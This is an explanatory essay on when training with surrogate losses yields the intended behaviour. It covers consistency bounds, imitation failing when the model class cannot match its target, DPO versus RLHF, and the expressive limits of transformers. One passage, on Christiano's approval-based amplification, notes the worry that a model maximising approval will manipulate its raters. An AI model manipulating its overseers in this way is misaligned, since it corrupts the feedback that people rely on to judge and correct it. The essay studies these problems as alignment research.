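### When the class contains a perfect classifier

In the 90/10 example, even the best model in the class makes mistakes. *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification* (Long and Servedio, 2013) shows that a consistent loss can fail even when the class contains a classifier that makes no mistakes.

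In one example, eight points are equally spaced around a circle, each with its own label. Four of them each make up 20% of the data, and the four between them make up 5% each. A linear model computes a score for each label and predicts the label with the highest score. Some linear model classifies all eight points correctly, but minimising a consistent version of the logistic loss over linear models produces one that misclassifies all four rarer points, an error rate of 20%.

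This loss treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question. It approaches its lowest value, zero, only if each label's score is very high at that label's own point and very low at the other seven. A linear score can't do that, because each point lies in the same direction as the sum of its two neighbours, so a score that is positive at a point must also be positive at at least one of the neighbours. Although the class contains a perfect classifier, it therefore contains nothing close to a global minimiser of this loss. The perfect classifier is in the same position as model c in the table.

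Another loss, due to Crammer and Singer, is zero whenever the right label's score beats every other score by at least 1. Multiplying all the weights of the perfect linear classifier by a large enough number meets this condition, so the rescaled classifier is a global minimiser. Long and Servedio prove that minimising the Crammer–Singer loss drives the error rate to zero whenever the class contains a perfect classifier and allows such rescaling. The loss is not consistent over all functions, because it can fail when the labels are noisy. The best loss for a limited class can therefore be one that does worse when the class is unlimited.

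Long and Servedio also compared the two losses on artificial data with ten labels and a hundred input features. A perfect linear classifier existed here too. Over five runs, accuracy on new examples averaged 87.5% with the consistent loss and 94.4% with the Crammer–Singer loss. The experiment doesn't show how often the difference matters with large networks, whose classes are much richer. Changing the model class can also solve the problem. *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* derives a different set of scoring functions that makes the yes-or-no losses reliable for the same kind of task.

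Noisy labels make it harder for a class to contain a global minimiser. If 60% of the people asked about an input answer yes, the logistic loss is lowest when the score corresponds to a 60% probability of yes. A model with different scores isn't a minimiser, even if it always gives the majority answer. In *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, Cheng and Duchi (2025) construct data where one linear classifier gives the more common label at every input, yet the minimiser of the surrogate loss among linear classifiers has weights almost at right angles to that classifier's.

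They propose collecting many labels for each input and training on the majority vote. As the number of votes grows, the noise disappears and the trained classifier's error rate approaches the lowest possible. The proof assumes that every input has a single most common label, that the class contains a model that always predicts it, and that scores can be multiplied by any positive number. Engineers can therefore sometimes bring a minimiser within reach by cleaning the labels, without enlarging the class. This would not help in the 90/10 example, because the labels are already free of noise and no choice of w gets both groups right.

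### Bounds for a particular class

The consistency theorem of Bartlett and colleagues compares a model with the best of all functions. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, developed guarantees that compare it with the best model in H instead. The general form is:

R(h) − R*(H) + M(H) ≤ Γ(R_φ(h) − R_φ*(H) + M_φ(H))

Here h is any model in H, R*(H) is the lowest error rate in H, and R_φ*(H) is the lowest average surrogate loss in H. Γ is a non-decreasing function with Γ(0) = 0. M(H) and M_φ(H) are minimizability gaps. A minimizability gap is the lowest average loss that a single model in H can achieve, minus the average loss when the best model in H is chosen separately for each input. The gap is zero for the class of all functions, because a single function can match the best model's output at every input.

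In the 90/10 example, w = 1 gives zero squared loss at x = 1, and w = −0.1 gives zero at x = 10. No single w does both, and the lowest average squared loss is about 0.9991, so M_φ(H) is also about 0.9991. The gap for the error rate is 0.1. With squared loss, the bound holds for Γ(t) = √t. At the minimiser, it limits the error rate only to √0.9991, or about 99.95%. The actual error rate is 90%, so the bound is correct but useless. If we add the constant b to the model, both gaps vanish and a model with zero loss must make no errors.

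A consistency bound for H is therefore informative only if the surrogate's gap is small. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) shows that, in ordinary multiclass classification, the gaps vanish for a family of losses including cross-entropy if H contains a perfect classifier. This no longer holds when the model may also pass a case to an expert. One loss the paper discusses for that setting has a consistency bound but can still miss a perfect solution in H. A system that can refer hard cases to a human therefore needs a separate analysis.

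### When training stops near the optimum

Training usually returns a model whose loss is slightly above the lowest in H. If this gap can be as large as ε, the guarantee holds only if every model in H whose loss is within ε of the lowest is aligned. With a, b and c from the table, the best model has a loss of 0 and the misaligned one has a loss of 1, so any gap below 1 is safe.

This also gives a less demanding condition on expressivity than the one-line proof, because H doesn't need to contain a global minimiser, only a model whose loss is close enough to the minimum. Suppose every function with a loss of at most L* + t is aligned, and the best model in H has a loss of L* + δ, with δ no greater than t. Training can then fall short of the best model in H by up to t − δ and still produce an aligned model. The approximation, estimation and optimisation errors together must not exceed t.

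In the exclusive-or task, the second-lowest possible error rate is 1/4, so t can be any number below 1/4 if only the exact function is acceptable. The best straight line has δ = 1/4, which is just too large. With twenty switches and equally likely settings, a single mistake adds less than one in a million to the error rate, so t must be smaller than that. If some mistakes are acceptable, t can be larger, but if a single catastrophic answer makes a model unacceptable, t must be smaller than the frequency of the rarest input on which such an answer is possible.

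For classification, the bounds for H describe how the guarantee weakens when training does not fully minimize the surrogate loss. If the gaps are zero, a model whose surrogate loss is within ε of the lowest in H has an error rate within Γ(ε) of the lowest in H. According to *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), Γ behaves like a square root near zero for common smooth losses, so halving Γ(ε) requires cutting ε to about a quarter of its value.

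When the gaps are large, nearly optimal models can behave in opposite ways. In the 90/10 example, w = 0.001 has a squared loss only about 0.001 above the minimum, but it misclassifies 10% of cases rather than the minimizer's 90%. A run that stopped early could return the better classifier, but only by luck.

Even when the exact optimum is good, near-optimal models can also fail. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) studies models that learn from people's preferences between two responses to the same prompt. The model scores both responses, and a surrogate loss, such as the logistic loss, is lower when the preferred one scores higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training language models on such comparisons, uses the logistic loss.

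Mohri and Zhong assume that the class can rank any single pair correctly, but that for some pairs of very similar responses, no model in it can make the scores differ by more than a tiny amount. For example, all the data might consist of one pair whose scores can differ by at most 0.01. The best model in the class then has a logistic loss of about 0.688. A model that gives every response a score of zero has a loss of about 0.693, so this model is within 0.005 of the optimum. Yet it ranks the pair wrongly if ties count in favour of the response that people rejected. By choosing ever more similar responses, they show that no excess loss above zero is small enough to guarantee a low ranking error on every dataset.

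The abstract of *Mind the Gap* makes the stronger claim that minimising the surrogate loss "to zero" can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. For the logistic loss, this is true only if "zero" refers to the excess loss over the best model in the class. Each wrongly ranked pair has a loss of at least log 2 (about 0.69), so if the average loss itself is near zero, the ranking error must be low. The failures in the proof also involve nearly interchangeable responses. Ranking these wrongly may do little harm, though a small difference in wording, such as a missing "not", can matter a great deal.

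A guarantee for near-optimal models is again possible if every model in H separates every pair of scores by at least γ. In the logistic case, with scaling constant β, Γ(t) is then t/(βγ). Neural networks generally can't satisfy this condition, because if their ranking of two responses reverses as the prompt varies continuously, the difference in scores must pass through zero. Mohri and Zhong therefore suggest changing the loss to penalise small margins, and requiring less separation between responses with similar meanings. This adds a term to the bound that grows when the class cannot produce the required separation, so the method still depends on expressivity.

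They also prove a result for finite datasets in which the preferences never conflict. If some model in the class ranks every pair correctly, and the class allows its scores to be multiplied by any positive number, then all the margins can be made arbitrarily large. The logistic loss can then be driven towards zero, which eliminates ranking errors. The result covers only the pairs in that dataset, and its assumption often fails in practice because people who compare responses often disagree.

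## What does training produce when the model cannot match its target?

When no model in the class can reproduce the target behaviour, training still returns one of them, and the loss determines which. Paul Christiano gives an example of how badly this can go in *Against mimicry*, an Arbital essay on AI systems that predict what their user would do and then do it. A human teaches a robot to stack blocks. The human succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the human's failures.

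We would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly. But the human never stacks them slowly, and the robot imitates the human best, by many natural measures of similarity, if it fails every time.

One such measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

KL(P‖Q) = the sum, over all outcomes x, of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical, and infinite if some outcome has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q. Swapping P and Q changes the result, so there are two divergences to check. Let f be the probability that the robot fails, so it stacks slowly with probability 1 − f.

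With the robot as P and the human as Q, the divergence is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the human never does. If the robot always fails, the divergence is log(1/0.05) = log 20, or about 3.0 nats. Failing every time is therefore the only policy with a finite divergence.

Now take the human as P and the robot as Q. Minimising this divergence amounts to minimising the log loss, the usual loss for training on demonstrations, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to what the human did. Every policy scores infinity here, because the human often stacks fast and the robot never does. To get a finite comparison, suppose the robot has a fixed 1% chance of stacking fast. The divergence is then:

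0.95 · log(0.95/0.01) + 0.05 · log(0.05/f)

This falls as f rises. A robot that fails 5% of the time and stacks slowly 94% of the time scores about 4.33, while one that fails 99% of the time scores about 4.18. The difference is small, but nothing outweighs it because slow success earns no credit.

If we ignore the 1%, the chance that the human and the robot do the same thing in a given trial is 0.05f, which is also highest when the robot always fails. Christiano adds that always failing makes the robot hardest to tell apart from the human, but that depends on the test. Someone who watches one trial and guesses who performed it can be right at most 97.5% of the time, whether the robot always fails or fails 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly.

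The example undermines the main attraction of imitation as a safety strategy, which is that a good copy never does anything its user wouldn't do. A robot that can't match its user doesn't have that guarantee, and here we wouldn't want it to, because we want the robot to stack slowly and the user wouldn't do that. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends imitation against six arguments that it could lead to human extinction, but those arguments are about very advanced learners, while Christiano's is about learners that can't match their target.

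### Changing what counts as close

An obvious fix is to give partial credit for near misses. When Hubinger, Christiano and Wei Dai discussed imitative amplification online in 2020, a commenter suggested using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves. To use it, someone first has to decide how far apart the outcomes are.

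Suppose slow success is 1 unit from fast success, and failure is 10 units from either. If the robot always fails, 0.95 of the probability has to move 10 units, so its distance from the human is 9.5. If it stacks slowly 95% of the time and fails 5% of the time, 0.95 moves 1 unit, so the distance is 0.95. If it always stacks slowly, the distance is 1.45, because the human's 5% of failures have to move too. The best imitation now stacks the blocks, though it also fails as often as the human does.

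These results depend on the chosen distances. If the distances were based on the blocks' positions after three seconds, a half-built tower might be closer to a collapsed pile than to a finished tower, and training could again favour failing. The commenter guessed that Christiano had in mind tasks with no good distance, such as answering questions in text, and another participant agreed. Shared wording, for example, may be a poor measure of the distance between proofs, because a correct proof can have few words in common with another correct proof yet differ from a flawed one in a single line.

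*Selective similarity metrics for imitation* describes a less demanding option, which scores a model partly on the probability it gives to human actions and partly on whether chosen averages of its behaviour match the human's. If the success rate were one of those averages, slow stacking would earn credit. The proposal leaves open how safe this is, since a model that does a task differently from a human may do it dangerously.

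The commenter also wondered whether the example was only about the robot's physical limits. If so, the human could operate the robot by remote control, so that every demonstration uses commands the robot can carry out. A reply listed other reasons why a robot might not learn a policy that its actions permit, including too little capacity, too little data and training that gets stuck. A model with too little capacity may be unable to copy demonstrations that contain only feasible movements, because it can't work out when to make them.

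### A target that outgrows the model

Christiano wrote in the same discussion that he was mostly worried about imitating an amplified agent. In imitative amplification, the model learns to imitate a human who can consult the latest model, so the target becomes more capable with each round. The model class stays the same unless someone enlarges it, so if the rounds continue, the amplified human will eventually give answers that no model in the class can produce.

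When the model can't match its target, training favours whichever imperfect copy has the lowest loss. Suppose the amplified human always answers a certain kind of question correctly with a three-digit number, and the model can't compute it. If the model guesses evenly among all 900 three-digit numbers, its log loss is log 900, or about 6.8. If it answers "I don't know" 90% of the time and guesses otherwise, its loss rises to log 9,000, or about 9.1. We would probably prefer the second model, but the amplified human never says "I don't know", so training removes that answer. This is why, in Wei Dai's summary of Christiano's view, approximating HCH (the ideal result of amplification) as closely as possible would not be good enough without a sophisticated notion of closeness.

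Christiano's fallback is to maximise something instead of imitating. If a robot's trainers rate each action highly when it helps to stack the blocks, the robot has a reason to stack slowly. Wei Dai thought the limits of imitation were one reason Christiano and Ought, a research organisation, had moved from imitative to approval-based amplification. William Saunders, who had discussed this with them by email, also thought that approval-based amplification could be outer aligned, but he had not yet written up the argument. He added that approval-based amplification was easier to test in experiments with people.

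Maximising approval brings back the worry that a model will manipulate the people who rate it. Christiano argues in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* that a weak model probably can't fool its user, so it can safely maximise approval, and that a very powerful one can imitate its user well. But real systems are likely to be strong in some respects and weak in others, so they may be able to manipulate people before they can imitate them.

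Wei Dai proposed keeping imitation and simplifying the target. Like a teacher with a child, the overseer would raise the difficulty until the model stopped learning, then lower it and try another way to improve. This would move the target back into the model class. Dai said he had received no reply to the idea.

### Meeting halfway

Christiano's own scheme for simplifying the target uses a game with three players. Hugh is the human, Arthur is the AI system in training, and Eva is a second AI system that tries to tell their work apart. Arthur and Hugh each try to make their work look like the other's, but Hugh must always accomplish the task.

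In the block-stacking case, Eva first notices that only Hugh stacks fast, so Hugh slows down, which he can do without failing. Arthur can now match him by stacking slowly. If Arthur fails, Eva can tell them apart, because Hugh no longer fails. If Hugh slowed down but still failed 5% of the time, Arthur would have a reason to fail 5% of the time too.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives another example, based on a 2004 algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. A human expert plays a video game and sometimes collects a star, which the AI player can't learn to do. Eva may settle on the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. The AI player then spends its training trying to collect stars and may end up with very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human in other ways. Christiano suggests that the human inspect Eva's rule, stop collecting stars, and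 keep trying for a high score. Eva then has to find a different rule, and the process repeats.

Hugh always succeeds, and Eva can by assumption tell success from failure. So if Arthur still fails when the game settles down, Eva has presumably found a way to divide successful methods into Hugh's and Arthur's, with neither player able to use the other's. Christiano calls what remains the intersection of their abilities, and it can be much weaker than either player. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can move, but they share no way of moving.

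The scheme also has practical limits. Hugh can adapt only if he understands how Eva tells his work from Arthur's, so she has to explain her judgments or be simple enough to inspect. Hugh may also need AI assistants to imitate Arthur's work. For instance, he might control a character by telling an AI to move it to a given point. To save labour, the three might play only on a random sample of Arthur's decisions, or on those that another system flags as possible mistakes. The method can at best train Arthur up to the intersection, so Christiano would still need amplification to go further.

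In return, no AI system in the game optimises for consequences in the world. Arthur's and Eva's objectives depend only on Eva's guesses, and Hugh chooses how to do the task. Christiano argues that this would make a carefully engineered catastrophe less likely. He also suspects that researchers already meet their systems halfway without calling it that, since they tend to demonstrate tasks by methods their current systems can copy. This seems plausible, but it works only while someone notices which methods the systems can manage.

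### Errors over many steps

The block-stacking example involved a single choice, but most imitation involves a sequence of choices. The standard method, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each situation the expert encountered. A small early error can lead the model into situations that the expert never demonstrated.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed how mistakes can compound when a learner imitates an expert. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert encounters, the learner departs from the expert with probability ε per step. In the worst case, the learner loses the reward at every step after its first mistake, so the total loss is at most of order ε · T². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that worst case loses about 5 steps' worth of reward on average. If the learner recovered immediately after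 each mistake, it would lose only 0.1. A self-driving car that drifts slightly, sees an unfamiliar view of the road and then drifts further is closer to the worst case.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, confirm that this bound is tight for a simple count of mistakes, even in an environment with only three states. But they show that the log loss does much better if the expert's policy is in the model class. Suppose the class H contains |H| policies, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the total reward over the whole task lies between 0 and 1. With n demonstrations, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

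expert's average reward − learner's average reward ≤ 8 · log(2|H|/δ)/n

The bound does not depend on the number of steps. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 1%, the learner loses at most about 0.015, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof is about whole attempts rather than single steps. The learner and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. The log loss over an attempt sums to the negative log probability of the whole attempt, so minimising it fits whole attempts directly.

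If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the total can reach T, and the bound grows in proportion to T. If the policy also uses separate parameters for every step, log |H| typically grows with T too, which restores the factor of T². Language models use the same parameters at every step, so they do not face this second problem in the same form. The guarantee is also weaker if the expert acts partly at random, and in general the error then falls only as 1/√n.

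Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training policies to imitate experts in a simulated walking task and an Atari game. With rewards scaled to a fixed range, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert did not grow as the tasks became longer, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly. They also prove that, for classes with shared parameters, letting the learner question the expert during training cannot in general improve on training with the log loss.

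### Errors over many steps when no copy is exact

These guarantees rest on the expert's policy being in the class. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask what happens when it isn't. Their main case is next-token prediction, in which a language model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it. They measure how far the learned distribution over whole sequences is from the target by the squared Hellinger distance:

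D²(P, Q) = the sum, over all sequences x, of (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

This runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that share no sequence. The hope is for a guarantee of the form

D²(learned model, target) ≤ C · D²(best model in H, target) + a term that vanishes as n grows

with a factor C that does not depend on the sequence length T.

The log loss gives no such guarantee, because C can be infinite. Suppose the target outputs "a" except one time in a million, when it outputs "b", and training must choose between two models. One always predicts "a", and the other gives "a" and "b" equal probability. Once a "b" appears in the data, the first model has infinite loss, so training returns the second.

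To exclude such cases, Rohatgi and colleagues assume that the target's probability for any token is at most W times the model's. They prove that C is at most of order T · log W/δ. A procedure that trains on separate parts of the data and chooses among the results can remove δ from this bound, but not T.

A small example shows where T comes from. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is of a rare kind, every answer is T words long, and each prompt has a single right answer. The class contains only two models:

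| Model | On common prompts | On rare prompts | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always right | Gives each right word a probability of 1% | 0.001 · T · log 100 ≈ 0.0046T |
| B | Gets one crucial word right half the time | Always right | 0.999 · log 2 ≈ 0.69 |

For answers of up to 150 words, training produces A, which is right on 99.9% of prompts. For longer answers, it produces B, which is wrong about half the time. The rare prompts are no more common when answers are longer, but each one adds a loss for every word, so a longer answer adds more to the total loss.

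The data contain enough information to avoid this. The ρ-estimator compares models on whole sequences and limits how much any one sequence can count. It picks A in the example at any length, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that its C is a constant. However, it requires searching for the model that does best against its strongest competitor in the class, which is impractical for large networks. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that any method that minimises a sum of separate losses for each step has, in some cases, a C that grows at least in proportion to T. The proof uses a class without shared parameters and a best model that is already extremely close to the target, so it may have little bearing on typical language models.

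For a simplified kind of language model with fixed features, they show that efficient algorithms cannot do much better than this, under a standard cryptographic assumption. With only two possible tokens, extra computation can reduce C to about T/K for any fixed K, though a larger K requires more computation. When a small model learns from a large one whose probabilities are available, mixing a little of the large model's prediction into the small model's during training makes the assumption about W unnecessary.

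All this assumes that the closest copy is a good one. For Christiano's robot, the squared Hellinger distance from the human is 2 − 2√(0.05f), where f is the probability that the robot fails. This distance is about 1.55 if the robot always fails and 1.90 if it fails 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly, so even an ideal procedure with C = 1 would train it to fail. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss of reward is at most D, so the guarantee is informative when some model in the class is close to the target. Here D is above 1 for every policy, so the bound is uninformative.

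Espinosa-Dice and colleagues let the learner practise in the environment, where it can find out which of its unavoidable mistakes are serious. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the expert across a set of candidate rewards. A simplified version of the blocks example shows that the result depends heavily on which candidates are in the set. If the only candidate gives 1 for a finished stack, the human scores 0.95 on average, a robot that always stacks slowly scores 1, and one that always fails scores 0. If the set also includes a candidate that rewards only stacks finished within 5 seconds, the human again scores 0.95 on it, but the robot scores 0 under any policy. The robot's worst shortfall is then 0.95 under every policy, so the method no longer favours slow stacking over failing.

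Practice has its own costs. In general, finding a policy even roughly as good as the best may take a number of queries proportional to the number of policies in the class, which can be as large as 2^T. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues avoid this with a condition on the class that they call approximate policy completeness. At the situations the expert encounters, they compare how much the best conceivable actions would improve on the current policy with how much the best policy in the class would. The largest possible gap, over all candidate rewards and current policies, is the completeness error, c. With unlimited demonstrations and a true reward among the candidates, their algorithm satisfies:

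expert's total reward − learner's total reward ≤ T · c + T² · ε + T · √(log(number of candidate rewards)/m)

Here ε is the inaccuracy of the policy search and m is the number of training rounds. More training can shrink the last two terms but not the first. If c stays bounded as tasks get longer, the part of the error due to misspecification grows only in proportion to T. But c can be as large as T, and then the bound is no better than the worst case for behaviour cloning.

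The algorithm saves time by starting practice from situations in the demonstrations, but a limited robot may never reach those situations. A humanoid robot, for example, might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without ever being able to get there. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore recommend adding situations from other data, such as mediocre attempts by a similar robot, so that practice covers what the best available policy would encounter. A robot that can't dunk a basketball would do better to practise a layup. In their experiments on simulated control tasks, adding these situations worked better than starting only from the expert's. Hugh's decision to stop collecting stars has a similar purpose, but in that case the human changes the demonstrations.

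### Learning from preferences

Engineers can also ask people which of two responses they prefer, so they don't need a demonstration that the model can match. Two common methods learn from such comparisons, and a limited model class affects them differently.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. Engineers first train a reward model to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. They then train the language model, called the policy, to maximize that score minus a penalty, which is β times the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model.

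Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. If any policy at all is allowed, there is a formula for the best policy π* given the starting policy π₀ and a reward r:

π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β)/Z

Here a is a response, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Turning this around gives:

r(a) = β · log(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + β · log Z

Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so the last term cancels. DPO therefore treats β · log(π(a)/π₀(a)) as the policy's implied reward, and adjusts the policy directly until these implied rewards predict people's choices. Both methods usually assume that people prefer one response to another with probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the first response's reward minus the second's. If the difference is 1, people choose the higher-reward response about 73% of the time.

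The shortcut is exact if the class contains π*. But real policy classes are limited, so the true reward may not match the implied reward of any policy in the class. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO then picks the implied reward whose predicted choices are closest to people's actual choices, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data. The policy can therefore depend on which comparisons the engineers collect, even with infinitely many comparisons that all follow the true reward.

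Their example has three possible responses, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities in the ratio e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1. The policy starts at θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, so the policy can't make both more likely than the third.

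Suppose almost all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first response's reward is 1 higher than the third's, and the policy's implied difference is βθ, so DPO sets θ to about 1/β. With β = 10, θ is about 0.1, and the probabilities become about 36.7%, 30.1% and 33.2%. The best response is now the least likely of the three, and the average reward has fallen to about 1.97. RLHF with an accurate reward model would instead have set θ to about −0.05 and raised the average reward to about 2.02.

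If the data had contained equal numbers of all three comparisons, DPO would also have gone in the right direction, with θ at about −0.04. So with the same loss, people and model class, training can improve or worsen the policy depending on the mix of pairs. If the model class contained all policies, the mix would not matter as long as the data included enough pairs to determine the reward differences.

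Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modification of DPO that adds variables to the fitted reward. The fitted reward can then differ from the policy's implied reward in directions that would not change the RLHF solution, at least near the starting policy. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO agreed with held-out human preferences more often than DPO did. Their analysis assumes a large β, which keeps the policy near its starting point, so the analysis is less informative about models that move far from that point.

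DPO falls short in this example because its policy class is limited, but RLHF also depends on what its reward model can represent. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compare the two methods when the policy class, the reward model class, both or neither are limited, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They score each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

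| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the ideal policy** | Both methods find the ideal policy | DPO finds the ideal policy, RLHF may not |
| **Policy class does not contain it** | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, DPO may not | Either may do better |

In the bottom right case, RLHF and DPO do equally well if the reward models can express exactly the rewards that the policies imply. If one class is more expressive than the other, RLHF does better in some examples and DPO in others, so engineers can't choose between the methods on expressivity alone.

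An online version of DPO collects new comparisons between responses sampled from the policy as it changes, instead of relying only on the original mix of pairs. This can help when the reward and policy classes are limited in the same way, and Shi and colleagues construct such a case in which online DPO beats RLHF. But when only the policy class is limited, they give a case in which online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling method designed to bring it closer to RLHF's objective.

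They also argue that the policy usually has to represent a harder function than the reward model does. A reward model only scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token in light of everything the starting model might write afterwards, so even a simple reward can require a complicated policy. This may explain why engineers have sometimes managed with small reward models. Shi and colleagues point to a 2022 system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy.

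The extra complexity also matters when both classes are rich enough but data are scarce. In a constructed task with two-token responses, the reward of the first token depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error can fall roughly as (k log d)/n, while DPO's can fall no faster than d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these rates are 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants. This is estimation error, so more comparisons would reduce it, unlike the error in the three-response example.

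To test the effects of limited model classes, Shi and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, using another model's scores as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weakened, but online DPO won when only the reward model was. Online DPO also won when both were weakened, which Shi and colleagues attribute to an especially weak reward model. The models are small by current standards, and freezing layers only limits what training can change, so the full architecture may still be able to represent the right policy.

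## Which behaviours can present models not represent?

The failures described so far arise when the model class cannot represent the target behaviour. A linear model cannot compute exclusive or, but engineers now use networks with billions of weights, and some well-known theorems seem to imply that such networks can represent almost anything.

George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and two colleagues published the best known of these universal approximation theorems in 1989. They showed that a network with a single hidden layer, given enough units in that layer, can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region of inputs to within any tolerance above zero everywhere in the region.

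For example, a network whose graph consists of ten straight pieces can approximate the curve x² between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.0025. With a hundred pieces, the error falls to 0.000025, but no finite number of pieces matches the curve exactly. The theorem doesn't limit the error outside the region. At x = 10, the ten-piece network outputs 18.1 instead of 100, because its last piece continues in a straight line.

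The theorem also sets no limit on the network's size. Parity, for example, is 1 when an odd number of switches are on, and exclusive or is parity for two switches. A network can compute any function of switches by using one hidden unit for each setting whose answer is 1. For the parity of 20 switches, that takes 524,288 hidden units. Another design needs only 20. Its first unit outputs 1 if at least one switch is on, its second if at least two are on, and so on. The output unit adds the first, subtracts the second, adds the third and so on. If three switches are on, the result is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

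The usual proofs assume weights of unlimited precision, while computers store each weight in a few bytes. They also show only that a suitable network exists, not that training would find it. For language models, the main gap is that the theorem allows a new network for every task and tolerance, whereas a language model has to handle short and long texts with the same weights.

### One pass through a transformer

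Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position gather information from other positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. One run through the stack is called a forward pass and produces one new token. A longer text requires more parallel computation in each layer but doesn't increase the number of layers.

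Complexity theorists describe such computations with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve at every input length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the length. The gates can include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Parity is in TC0 because the 20-unit design above has the same depth however many switches there are.

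Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a single forward pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC0, if the number of bits in each internal value grows at most in proportion to log n for a text of n tokens. This seems a fair model of real systems, since log₂ n is only about 20 for a million tokens. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything computable assumed infinite precision. If the number of bits is constant, a pass can solve only problems in the smaller class AC0, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's (2026) survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. AC0 is TC0 without the majority gates, and it provably excludes parity.

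Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the limit comes from parallelism. A transformer processes all positions at once, which makes it practical to train on huge amounts of text. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits.

### Five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a different coin under each, and the input is a list of swaps, such as "exchange the first and the fourth". The task is to find which coin ends up first. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so someone who follows the swaps one at a time needs very little memory. A single forward pass can't follow a long list one swap at a time, because the list can have far more swaps than the network has layers.

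In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that tracking five objects in this way is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. So if one transformer could do it in a single pass at every length, TC0 would equal NC1. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is not even known whether TC0 contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. Other familiar limits, such as those on solving systems of linear equations, also depend on unproved conjectures.

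Even if the conjecture is true, the limit may matter only for very long sequences. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in the same way until one remains. A million swaps take 20 rounds. If each round took four layers, a model with 100 layers could manage 25 rounds, enough for over 33 million swaps. The theorem rules out only a fixed model that works at every length, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their results are asymptotic and concern exact solutions. So if a present model loses track after fifty swaps, the TC0 limit is probably not the reason.

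This shortcut works because any sequence of swaps, however long, has the same result as a single rearrangement of five cups. For many other problems, including some kinds of planning, nobody knows a similar way to compress a long chain of steps.

### Writing out intermediate steps

Most current systems can write intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The model runs another forward pass after each token, reading what it has written so far, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the length of the text. In the cups example, it can write down the new arrangement after every swap, so each pass needs only the last arrangement and the next swap.

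*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps. The table combines its results with those in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, which gives a tighter limit for log n steps.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
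| About n | Any task that needs only a fixed amount of memory and one reading of the input, such as the cups, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything computable |

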